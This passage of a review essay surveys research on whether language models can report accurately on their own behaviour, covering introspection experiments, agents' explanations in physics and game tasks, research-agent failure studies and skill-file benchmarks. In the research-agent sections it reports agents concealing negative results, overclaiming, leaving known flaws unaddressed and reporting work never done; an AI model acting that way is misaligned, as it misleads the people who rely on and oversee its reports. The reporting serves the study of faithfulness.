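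Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of +60 and floor area a weight of −40, and two condos are equal on everything else. The first rates 0.9 for height and 0.8 for area, so these features add 54 − 32 = 22 to its score. The second rates 0.5 and 0.1, so they add 30 − 4 = 26, and Macbeth chooses it even though its ceiling is lower, because it is also smaller.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 such choices per decision-maker, without showing them the weights. They then had each model make 50 new choices for each decision-maker and used these to estimate the weights it was using. In separate conversations that included no choices, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature. They asked the original models, which had not been trained on the choices, the same question. The table shows how closely each set of weights correlated with the weights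 estimated from the fine-tuned models' choices.

| Compared with the weights behind the model's choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that the researchers had assigned | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights that the fine-tuned model reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights that the original model reported | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The last row rules out common sense as the main explanation. Knowing that most buyers like high ceilings wouldn't help anyone guess that this Macbeth prefers low ones. The scores compare the models' descriptions with the weights they actually used, so they measure faithfulness rather than accuracy.

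At a correlation of 0.5, about one report in three still gets the direction of a preference wrong, such as saying the model prefers high ceilings when it prefers low ones. This estimate assumes that the reported and actual preference weights both follow a bell curve around zero. Further training on correct reports raised the correlations to about 0.75, close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people choosing homes.

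Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Training on Macbeth's choices may also have taught the model to report the right weights, which it can then do without accessing whatever drives its choices.

### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

An accurate report of Macbeth's weights doesn't establish privileged access either, because the researchers estimated those weights from the choices alone, well enough to grade the model's reports against them. To show privileged access, a model has to report its weights more accurately than an observer who has the same record of its behaviour.

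Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, built a test of this kind. They first recorded how one model, such as Llama 3.1 70B, answered many short prompts. Then they trained that model, and separately a second model such as GPT-4o, to predict features of Llama's answers. A typical question quotes the start of a sentence and asks for the second character of the word Llama would use to complete it. If the question asked for the whole word, Llama could simply complete the sentence instead of predicting its own answer. Both models trained on the same number and mix of examples, and the researchers tested both on new kinds of prompt without a chain of thought.

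| What the models had to predict | Predicted by the model itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Features of Llama 70B's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Features of GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Whether pressure or a hint would sway Llama 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

On short answers, each model predicts itself better than the other model predicts it, so the advantage can't come from one model being more capable. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had already learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour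 21.7% of the time, although it hadn't been trained to predict the new behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. Given "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally arrive at "Fuji" and then report the second letter, "u". This would be a limited kind of privileged access, because the model could report what it would say but not why. Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed on longer answers. When asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the main character's name in a story they would write, they did no better than always guessing the most common result, perhaps because a model can't compose a whole review internally before writing its first word.

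The last row of the table matters most for anyone who wants to rely on self-reports, because it is useful to know whether a model would abandon its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" The model scored 74.5% when predicting this about itself, well above the 50% baseline, but a different model trained on the same record did just as well.

### The contrary result on knowledge of language

Song and colleagues looked for privileged access in 21 open models without any fine-tuning. They took pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure uses the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences:

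direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

For the other measure, they asked the model questions such as which of the two was the better English sentence, and recorded how strongly it favoured one reply. If a model has privileged access, its replies should match its own probabilities more closely than those of another model, even a very similar one. The set included models that differed only in their random starting numbers, which makes them about as similar as two separate language models can be.

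Song and colleagues found that a model's replies matched the probabilities of similar models somewhat better than those of dissimilar ones. Once they accounted for similarity, the replies matched the model's own probabilities no better than those of other models. Even within a single model, the correlation between replies and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. They repeated the experiment with a choice between two possible next words, in ordinary text, nonsense sentences and random strings of words, and again found no sign that models had privileged access to their own probabilities.

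Fine-tuning explains part of the conflict with Binder and colleagues. Before they fine-tuned their models on 30,000 examples, those models also predicted their own behaviour only about as accurately as always guessing the most common answer would, so the two studies roughly agree about models without this training.

Song and colleagues also point out that *Looking Inward* did not control for similarity. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so Llama may learn more easily from a record of its own behaviour because the record comes from the same sort of model, even if Llama has no access to itself. A model very similar to Llama would have been a fairer comparison. The experiment with changed behaviour partly answers this, because the old and new versions of GPT-4o were very similar and the predictions still matched the new version's behaviour.

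The two studies also asked different kinds of questions. Song and colleagues mostly asked about English, and a model can judge whether a sentence is grammatical from what it has read about grammar. Binder and colleagues asked what the model itself would answer. A model could have some access to its own likely answers but not need it for a question about subject-verb agreement. Song and colleagues' null result is therefore strong evidence that a model's judgements about language are a poor guide to its own probabilities, but weaker evidence that it cannot report on itself when asked to.

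### Reruns on newer models

Later tests have not settled whether models have privileged access to their own behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. The researchers compared self-trained with cross-trained predictors, using Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found no privileged access. This fits the earlier failure to predict the effect of "Are you sure?", since both tests involve predicting how a change in the input would alter the answer.

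*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the opposite for free-form explanations. A model's explanations of its own answers helped outside models predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models did, even when those other models were stronger. Part of this advantage may come from chains of thought that only the model could read, but Gemma 3 models, which are not reasoning models, also showed the advantage. However, the other models came from different model families, so the objection about similarity applies here too.

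Training a model to predict itself can also change the behaviour it is supposed to predict. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Gemma's behaviour barely changed during such training, but Llama's changed so much that the trained model partly described how it had behaved before. Scoring it against its old answers would therefore overstate its self-knowledge. By contrast, *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that four models, including Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, gave explanations after training that matched their current behaviour more closely than their original behaviour.

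Even the temperature example, in which Gemini correctly inferred that its word choice was not very random, looks less impressive now. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, cites a 2026 paper by Song and colleagues in which models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models'. The review concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. That seems fair, but many of these reruns used fairly small models that anyone can download, so they can't show whether the leading commercial models of 2026 would do better.

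### From a fixed habit to many steps of reasoning

A model trains on many examples of the same habit (50 choices in Macbeth's case) before anyone asks about it, whereas its reasoning about a new problem happens once. An agent that has spent an hour on a slow website has not trained on that hour, so it cannot have learned a description of its work from training, as a model may have learned a description of Macbeth's preferences. Plunkett and colleagues tested only choices between options with numerical features, and leave open whether their results extend to other processes.

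Most of the trained habits show up in a single letter, word or number. Multi-step work includes false starts, changes of plan and decisions that depend on earlier results. The evidence on long answers and triggers suggests that self-reports get worse as behaviour becomes more like this.

It is also unclear what a correct report shows about how the model produced it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient for introspection in a strong sense. A model that simulates its answer uses its internal states, but so does a model that judges the sentiment of a review, which is not usually called introspection. They argue that a model must also represent its own states as states, and that accurate reports alone cannot show that it does. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) likewise calls for evidence about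 the mechanism. Researchers look for such evidence with methods such as concept injection, in which they plant a concept in the model's internal activity and ask the model whether it detects it.

A user who only needs a true report may not care where it came from. These experiments also deliberately hide the model's earlier text, which matters more in practice. An agent summarising an hour of work can usually reread at least some of its chain of thought and action record, so its summary depends heavily on how well it reads them, which these experiments do not measure.

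## Open-ended tasks where agents succeed and then explain the success

An agent working on a research problem must decide for itself what to measure. It runs experiments, picks a method that seems to work, and writes a report explaining why it works. That explanation is a general lesson, because readers will rely on it in conditions the agent never tried. A researcher can compare the explanation with the agent's tables and logs.

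### A physics problem with a known answer

Eulig (2026), in *Position*, gave coding agents a simulation of a detector buried in ice that records when each photon of light from a passing particle arrives. The agents had to find out whether these arrival times could distinguish electrons from their heavier relatives, muons. Each agent could run six simulations of 50 events, with the particle passing 10 to 25 metres from the detector.

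Eulig already knew a measure that works. A muon leaves a long straight track and gives off light at a fixed angle, so the detector gets a short burst from the one stretch of track whose light points at it, followed by a trickle of stray light. An electron sets off a compact shower of other particles, whose light arrives spread over about 10 nanoseconds (ns). The measure is the share of an event's photons that arrive within a short time W of the first one:

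early share(W) = photons arriving less than W after the first ÷ all photons in the event

When W is about 1 ns, the share is higher for muons. An obvious alternative, the standard deviation of the arrival times, is 2 to 4 ns larger for muons at 20 and 25 metres but nearly the same for both particles at 10 metres.

Eulig ran 20 episodes with Claude Opus 4.6, five for each of four prompts, and eight with two Gemini 2.5 models. Eulig counts an episode as a "correct answer, wrong mechanism" failure if the agent's method reproduces the claimed result on the agent's own data, but the explanation either conflicts with that data or is more general than the agent's tests support.

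| Prompt | What the agent received | Cases, Claude | Cases, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The question only, with a free choice of distances | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| B | The question and five compulsory steps, including a section on what could be wrong | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| C | The formula for the early share and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| D | Two measures to compare, with a false claim in the background text | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

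The zeros are less impressive than they look, because some agents gave no explanation that could be wrong. Under prompt B, four of the five Claude agents chose measures such as the total number of photons and gave no physical explanation for them. Excluding prompt C, which gave agents the answer, 14 episodes included an explanation. Seven of these were cases, and in an eighth both the explanation and the result failed.

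None of the five agents under prompt A chose the 1 ns share as its main measure. All five Claude agents under prompt C reproduced it and warned that it becomes unreliable at 25 metres, where only about four photons arrive per event. So the model could carry out the right analysis and describe its limits once it had the formula. Under prompt B, two agents described the correct physics of the late light without any hint. Their description implies a narrow time window, but neither chose one.

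### A time window that measured the wrong thing

In all three Claude cases under prompt A, the agent realised that early light matters but mistakenly defined "early" as the first 20% to 25% of the event's own time range instead of a fixed number of nanoseconds. The table compares this relative window with the fixed one, which Eulig computed afterwards from the same events.

| Window | Distance | Electrons | Muons |
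|---|---|---|---|
| First 20–25% of the event's time range | 10 m | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| First 20–25% of the event's time range | 25 m | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| First 1 ns | 10 m | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| First 1 ns | 17 m | 0.14 | 0.28 |

At 10 metres the relative window separates the particles well, which the agents attributed to the compact electron shower producing a sharper burst of early light. But in the fixed window, muons show more early light than electrons.

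Two invented events show how this can happen:

| Event | Arrival times (ns) | Share in the first quarter of its range | Share in the first 1 ns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron | 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 100 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Muon | 0, 0.5, 12, 20, 30 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

A single late photon at 100 ns stretches the electron event's time range, so the first quarter of that range lasts 25 ns and includes almost all its photons. In the agents' data, an electron event typically had 114 photons and a muon event 14, so electron events had many more chances to include a late photon. The relative window mostly reflected the number of photons. At 25 metres, the counts even out and the difference between the two event types disappears.

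None of the three agents computed the fixed window, but they noticed that the separation faded with distance and limited their claims accordingly. Eulig concludes that an agent can be honestly cautious about where a method works and still make a false claim about why it works. Someone who checks an agent's report by looking for caveats could therefore miss a false explanation.

The coding of these three cases is open to dispute. The relative window was a secondary measure in all three reports, which led with other statistics. Eulig also reads every explanation as a claim about the underlying physics. One agent wrote that electrons have a higher early fraction than muons. At close range, this is true of the fraction the agent had defined, and a more lenient coder might have accepted the sentence.

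### Rejecting one false claim and making another

Prompt D tests whether agents give up a belief when their data contradict it. Its background text contained the false claim that electrons should have more early light. All five Claude agents computed the share of light that was early, found that it was higher for muons, and said that the claim was wrong.

In episode 19, the agent did this and then recommended the spread of arrival times as the best measure. It explained that light from different points along the muon's track arrives 10 to 15 ns apart. By that explanation, the difference between muons and electrons should be largest at 10 metres, but in the agent's table the muon spread there was 6.73 ns, barely above the 6.52 ns for electrons. The agent also dismissed the early share because, it said, which particle had the higher value changed with distance. In its table, muons had the higher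 early share at all three distances (0.365 against 0.170, 0.365 against 0.200, and 0.363 against 0.338).

Eulig takes this as evidence that honesty is local, meaning that an agent can follow the evidence at one step and ignore it at the next. The prompt may explain part of the failure. According to its background text, muons should have the larger spread because their light comes from a range of distances. The agent may have repeated this reason, since its explanation closely resembles that sentence. The prompt required the agent to check whether muons had the larger spread at every distance, but not whether the suggested reason was correct. It also required a physical explanation for the chosen measure, so saying "I don't know why this works" would have broken the instructions.

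### Two checks on an explanation

Eulig proposes a regime-shift check, which tests an explanation in conditions that the agent didn't use to support it:

1. Find the agent's stated reason why its measure separates the particles.
2. Turn it into a prediction with a direction, such as "electrons have the larger spread at 20 metres".
3. Look up the data for that distance, or run one more simulation.
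4. If the prediction fails, send the explanation to a person for review.

One Gemini 2.5 Flash agent claimed that electron events have a larger spread than muon events at every distance. This was true in its data at 10 metres (5.68 against 4.73 ns), but muons had the larger spread at 20 metres (10.25 against 9.10 ns) and at 25 metres. The agent already had all of these numbers, so it could have checked the claim without collecting more data.

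This check flags four of the seven cases. The other three, which use the relative window, need a recomputation check: someone has to calculate the correct measure on the agent's data and see whether the explanation still holds. That works only when the correct measure is already known, so it suits replications better than new discoveries.

The seven-out-of-seven result is weaker than it sounds because Eulig designed the checks after coding the cases. An explanation can also pass the checks and still be wrong. The checks can raise false alarms too. So few photons arrive at 25 metres that even the correct 1 ns share came out in the wrong order in 11 of 26 single runs. A single extra run at that distance would wrongly flag the right explanation about four times in ten. More events per run would fix this, and a false alarm takes up only a reviewer's time.

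The study is a workshop position paper that covers one simulation, and Eulig was the only coder. The Gemini agents ran in a different harness from Claude, so the differences between models could come from the software around them. Eulig claims only that the failure exists, and the evidence is good enough for that, since the simulation data are public and anyone can recompute the numbers. The study does not measure faithfulness, because Eulig coded the explanations in the final reports without checking that they matched the reasoning behind the agents' choices.

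### A wrong theory that survived a won level

A game with several levels tests an explanation quickly, because the next level may depend on something the player has misunderstood. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 135 turn-based games that come without instructions, so an agent has to explore and work out the goal. At least two people without special training solved each game.

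*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026), from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, examines 160 replays by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, then had coding agents compare the models' moves and reasoning with it. A person checked the findings. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so the analysis of that model relies on a separate run in a mode meant to draw out fuller descriptions of its thinking. The model's official score does not come from that run.

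In the game ka59, Opus won the first level in 37 actions while acting on a false theory, that a click teleports the active character. The level was easy enough to win anyway. The second level required matching shapes and pushing objects, but by then Opus had turned its theory into the rule "click each target to fill it", and it never recovered.

This case is better evidence of faithfulness than most of the puzzle results. In the second level of ka59, the stated rule and the true one happened to call for different moves, which gave a test that ConceptARC lacked. Opus kept clicking on targets, as its stated rule implied, so the rule apparently described what the model was acting on accurately, even though it was a bad lesson.

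A correct lesson from the first level was not always enough for the next one. In ar25, a game where objects move as mirror images, ARC Prize found that Opus understood the mirroring by step 4 and won the first level. On the second level, it discovered that the mirror's axis could be moved, but then started inventing rules about punching holes.

GPT-5.5, by contrast, often mentioned the right idea but did not settle on it. In ar25 it named the mirror effect, then compared the game with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. The test set-up may be partly responsible. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the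 score of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in this result, but a model that must work out the game again at every move will find it hard to stick to a theory.

### Newer models on the same games

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The scoring is harsh. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is the square of the ratio of human actions to model actions, so a model that needs ten times as many actions as a person gets 1%. Later levels also count for more, so a model can win a level or two and still score close to zero.

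Scores have since risen very fast. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for that model in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for Astra in September on the standard harness. Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness that preserves its reasoning between moves.

Replays of these newer models suggest that they form better theories. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. ARC Prize found that Astra kept compact symbolic notes on objects, rules and plans. In a separate set-up where Astra could run code, it wrote programs for a maze game with guards. One program compared its predictions with later observations, which is close to the check that Eulig's agents failed to make.

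ARC Prize does not report how often these models won a level with a wrong theory, but there is indirect evidence that this became rare for Astra. On the harness that preserves its reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels, and a player who carries a false theory from one level to the next should usually waste actions. But the games have fixed rules and respond to every action, whereas the agents in the physics study got no such feedback when an explanation was wrong.

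Progress was also uneven. In June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 stated the mirror rule of ar25 by the fifth frame but later committed to a wrong sub-goal. It also reported that Opus 4.7 never stated the rule, although the May analysis credits that model with a correct reading by step 4. The two accounts may describe different runs. If they describe the same one, the assessment depends heavily on who reads the replay.

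A model may state a rule early without having learned it from the game. The Decoder also reports on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In one game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making any moves, so it must have guessed them from the opening screen and games it already knew. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be an isolated setback, and Opus 5 did improve across Witness as a whole.

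### Flaws that agents found and left in place

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, looked for similar failures on a much larger scale. They turned published papers and problems from an existing benchmark into 100 research tasks in seven scientific fields, and withheld the published results. Eight combinations of model and harness attempted every task, for a total of 800 runs. A judging agent then checked each run's code, logs, data and report for 45 types of failure that human experts had identified.

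Confirmation bias is one of the 45 types. Several of the others involve the same habit of protecting a conclusion from the evidence:

| Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent finds a critical flaw in its own work but reports the conclusion unchanged | 82.5% |
| It claims too much and conceals negative results | 78.1% |
| Its conclusion does not follow from its method | 77.5% |
| It leaves contradictory evidence unaddressed | 60.8% |
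| It succeeds for the wrong reason | 43.8% |
| It reasons backwards from the conclusion it wants | 39.2% |

In one run, an agent forecasting energy demand for heating and cooling noticed that the baseline it was comparing its method with was broken, and it reported the problem accurately. A one-line change would have repaired the baseline, but the agent left it broken. It then ignored the problem in its abstract, the summary that most readers would see, and opened with a claim that depended on the broken baseline.

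Fei and colleagues also found that agents reported work they had never done. These reports are false statements about actions rather than faulty explanations. For both kinds of failure, they stress that the contradicting evidence was usually in the agent's own files. They argue that the models do not routinely check their output against their findings and revise it, and that stronger models alone are unlikely to fix this. The counts fit the first claim well, but the second is a forecast, and they did not test whether a harness could force the revision.

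The percentages should be treated with some caution. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the judge's agreement with them on individual failures was 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is good, but agreement was lower for some kinds of failure. The researchers treat one group of labels, which includes the most common failure in the table, as less certain throughout. The judge also had to examine every stage of a run in depth, and a quality checker sent back thin analyses. Both may have encouraged the judge to find problems, and it recorded an average of almost 16 failures per run.

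### Agents that gave up their better-sounding claims

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found that agents did not oversell their work. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

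The researchers read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. The agents started with marketable claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. In one run, a late result seemed to overturn the agent's negative finding, and the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five.

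Agents can also overclaim from negative results. One agent had to design a way to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. It tried six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap" and a "proof by example" fallacy. In its own final review, the agent made much the same point, that failure with six hand-designed statistics does not establish that there is no advantage to be found.

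These agents found a central flaw but did not rethink the project, as happened in most of the runs that Fei and colleagues studied. They usually responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One reviewer found the text so hedged that it obscured what the agent had done.

The two studies still reached different conclusions about concealment, which Fei and colleagues found in most runs. Kirgis and colleagues defined it differently, looking for deception that would win a high score. Their agents also had several sources of criticism and had to submit a paper even if they found nothing, which may have pushed them towards negative results. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol also ended in an honestly reported negative finding. But the team studied only two research questions, and it discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve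 itself rapidly. Their results show that agents can report failures honestly under close supervision, but not how often they do so elsewhere.

### The same widening in summaries of other people's research

Defending its own work may not fully explain why an agent overstates its findings, because some models also overstate findings in other people's work. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten models and checked whether each summary drew a broader conclusion than the original. Three of the models did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

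A change of tense or a missing qualifier can be enough to widen a claim. For example, "The drug reduced heart attacks in the patients studied" becomes "the drug reduces heart attacks", which leaves out the limits of the trial. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, point out that scientists often write such unqualified sentences themselves, so models have many examples to learn from.

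Peters and Chin-Yee report that the odds of a summary containing a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for models as for people summarising the same material (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). They describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds are not the same as probability. If 10% of human summaries overgeneralised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 35% of model summaries did, which is three and a half times the human rate.

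PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* notes that experts wrote the human summaries, which set a high standard, and that most of the texts were medical. The models date from early 2025 or before. The newer of these tended to do worse than the older ones, but that trend may not have continued.

Asking for accuracy did not help. Peters told Healthcare in Europe that people may expect a more reliable summary if they ask a model to avoid inaccuracies, and that the findings "prove the opposite". A model that broadens claims when summarising results that aren't its own may also tend to do so when reporting its own research. If so, telling it to be careful would be a poor substitute for checking each claim against the data.

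## Tests of whether a model's own notes improve its later work

Checking every claim in a model's lesson against the data takes a lot of expert time. A cheaper test is to give the lesson to an agent as a note and see whether the agent does better on tasks that played no part in writing it. The agent attempts the same tasks with and without the note:

value of the note = share of tasks passed with it − share passed without it

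Suppose an agent that has sped up one website writes "always start with the slowest query". If agents that read this note speed up 60 of 100 other websites, and agents without it speed up 50, the note raised the success rate by 10 percentage points. The tasks have to be new, because a note about an old task may contain its solution. The score measures whether a lesson is useful, which is related to, but different from, whether it is true.

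People use words like "notes", "memory" and "skills" for three different things:

- **Instructions written before any attempt.** The model draws on what it learned in training, so these aren't a report on its own work at all.
- **Lessons distilled from finished attempts.** These are general lessons, and have to hold for other tasks.
- **Summaries that let an agent continue the same long task.** These are self-summaries, and only have to be right about the task in hand.

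### Instructions written before any attempt

Many agents can now read skill files, which are written instructions for a type of task. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) measured how much these files help. It used 87 tasks from fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science, each with an automatic pass-or-fail test and skill files that people had selected. Eighteen combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times with the files and three times without. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without the files to 50.5% with them.

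The researchers also had three of the combinations write their own files. In one session, the model read the task and explored the working environment, with instructions to write skill files but not solve the task. The model then attempted the task in a fresh session with only those files.

| Model and harness | Pass rate without files | Change with self-written files | Change with human-selected files |
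|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | −8.1 points | +18.2 points |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | −11.3 points | +19.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | −11.5 points | +24.8 points |

In an earlier version of *SkillsBench*, models scored only 1.3 points lower with self-written files than with no file. The deficit is larger in the latest version, but that version includes self-written files only as a side test on three combinations, so the increase may not mean that models have become worse at writing them.

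Neither figure measures whether models can learn from experience, because the model had not yet attempted the task when it wrote the file. The model that read the files already had the same general knowledge, so it is not surprising that they failed to help, but it is more surprising that they did harm. In the logs, Li and colleagues found three causes: some agents never found the files, writing the files displaced work on the task, and some files contained confident mistakes. Only the last concerns the quality of the lessons, and its effect can't be separated from the other two using the pass rates.

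The gain of 16.6 points is also a best case, because the researchers rejected candidate tasks on which the files made no measurable difference and used files from the top quarter by quality. Even so, models did worse with the files on 13 of the 87 tasks, usually because a file prescribed one correct procedure without explaining when it applied or offering a simpler alternative. Compact files added 19.0 points on average, but exhaustive documentation added only 0.7. A correct lesson can therefore still do harm if it omits its limits or hides the useful part among too much detail.

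### Lessons distilled from finished attempts

*Reflexion* (Shinn and colleagues, 2023) is an early system of this kind. Its agent writes reflections on an attempt and has them in its prompt when it tries again. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) stores lessons from both successes and failures, and retrieves those that seem relevant to a new task.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Skill*, merged the lessons into a single skill file instead. They took 400 spreadsheet problems, used 200 to produce lessons and kept the other 200 for testing. Their method has four steps:

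1. An agent attempts the 200 learning problems, and a checker marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. Copies of the same model each study one attempt and propose a change to the skill file. After a failure, the copy can open the spreadsheet, compare it with the correct answer and try out a fix. If it can't explain the failure, it makes no proposal.
3. The model merges the proposals in several rounds, keeping advice that recurs and dropping advice that fits only one case.
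4. The agent attempts the 200 test problems with the finished file.

The table shows the results for two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, each using lessons from its own attempts.

| Skill file | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 19.0% |
| Written by a model from general knowledge | 26.2% | 20.2% |
| The same file, revised after the attempts | 40.2% | 24.5% |
| Written by people | 48.3% | 9.7% |
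| The human file, revised after the attempts | 69.8% | 29.7% |

Unlike *SkillsBench*, this experiment could separate the effect of general knowledge from that of finished attempts. A file written from general knowledge had almost no effect, but revising it based on those attempts raised the larger model's score by 14 points. The attempts therefore supplied something the model had not already put in the file. However, the model could see the correct answers while diagnosing its failures, which an agent at work usually cannot.

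Many of the lessons are plainly true. The most common were to recalculate formulas and read them back after writing, check the target cells before submitting, and delete rows in an order that does not corrupt the sheet. Any experienced spreadsheet user could confirm these, so in this case the better score probably came from true lessons.

The largest gain in the study came from a file that the smaller model wrote from its failed attempts, which raised the larger model's score on questions about Wikipedia tables from 23.7% to 81.4%. The same file added just 1 point on the held-out spreadsheet problems, which were much closer to the original ones. The human-written spreadsheet file also raised the table score, from 21.5% to 74.7%. Without any file, the model was probably failing at some practical step, such as opening the table properly, which several different sets of instructions would fix.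 A big improvement on a new type of task can come from one piece of practical advice, so it is not good evidence of a deep general lesson.

Ni and colleagues also compared their merged file with retrieval in the style of *ReasoningBank*, using the same attempts for both. Retrieving the single most similar lesson for each problem gave 56.0% for the larger model and 20.5% for the smaller one, while the merged file gave 69.8% and 29.7%. Ni and colleagues ran both methods themselves, and a system that retrieved several lessons might have done better.

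### Learning from success and from failure

Lessons from failures can make an agent worse. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built skill files from sets of five attempts, which ranged from all successes to all failures, and tested the files on matched tasks. Two of the three task sets came from Terminal-Bench, where an agent carries out tasks at a command line.

| Model and task set | No notes | File from five successes | File from five failures |
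|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Terminal-Bench 2 | 59.4% | 75.5% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, *SkillsBench* | 50.8% | 72.5% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Terminal-Bench Pro | 53.9% | 74.5% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Terminal-Bench 2 | 50.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, *SkillsBench* | 47.6% | 74.3% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Terminal-Bench Pro | 56.2% | 66.9% | 46.2% |

In all six rows, files written from successful attempts helped and files written from failed attempts hurt. A failed attempt is evidence against what the agent did but doesn't show what would have worked, so the model has to guess. That guess may be wrong, as was the theory that Claude Opus 4.7 carried from one game level to the next.

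Ni and colleagues got useful lessons from failures, most likely because their model could check its guesses. When they replaced the checking with a single reading of the log, the resulting files of lessons were worse in most settings. Their files also drew on many different problems, which makes recurring mistakes easier to see.

Jiang and colleagues then studied how the files affected the agents by sampling 240 attempts, comparing runs with and without notes, and sorting the effects into types. In 65.7% of the skill cases, the file mainly made the agent's procedure more consistent, for example by giving it a reliable order of set-up steps and checks. It supplied a missing fact in only 4.5%. If that is right, many of these "lessons" are closer to checklists than to discoveries about the task. A checklist can be very useful, but it gives little evidence of whether a model has understood why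 its earlier attempt succeeded.

### Repeated tasks and new tasks

A note can also help because another agent has already solved the same task. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) tested a system that their company, Zep, sells. A strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, attempted the tasks in three benchmarks, and the system turned the model's verified successes into skill files. Three weaker models then attempted the same tasks with and without the files, at several levels of reasoning effort. Scores were higher with the files in all 26 combinations, by between 4.5 and 18.8 points.

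Most of the improvement was on tasks that Opus had solved. The figures below come from 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. Opus attempted each task four times.

| How often Opus solved the task | Number of tasks | Average gain for the weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| All four times | 40 | 17.0 points |
| One to three times | 27 | 5.0 points |
| Never | 30 | 0.6 points |

This pattern is good evidence that the content of the files matters, because the benefit of a longer prompt would not be limited to the tasks that Opus had solved. We would also expect this pattern if the files mostly let a weaker model repeat a stronger model's work. Some of the bank's tools have names that end in an unguessable number. An agent normally has to find these names in a knowledge base, but the skill files contained them. Chalef and colleagues did not separate the effect of having the names from the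 effect of having a good procedure.

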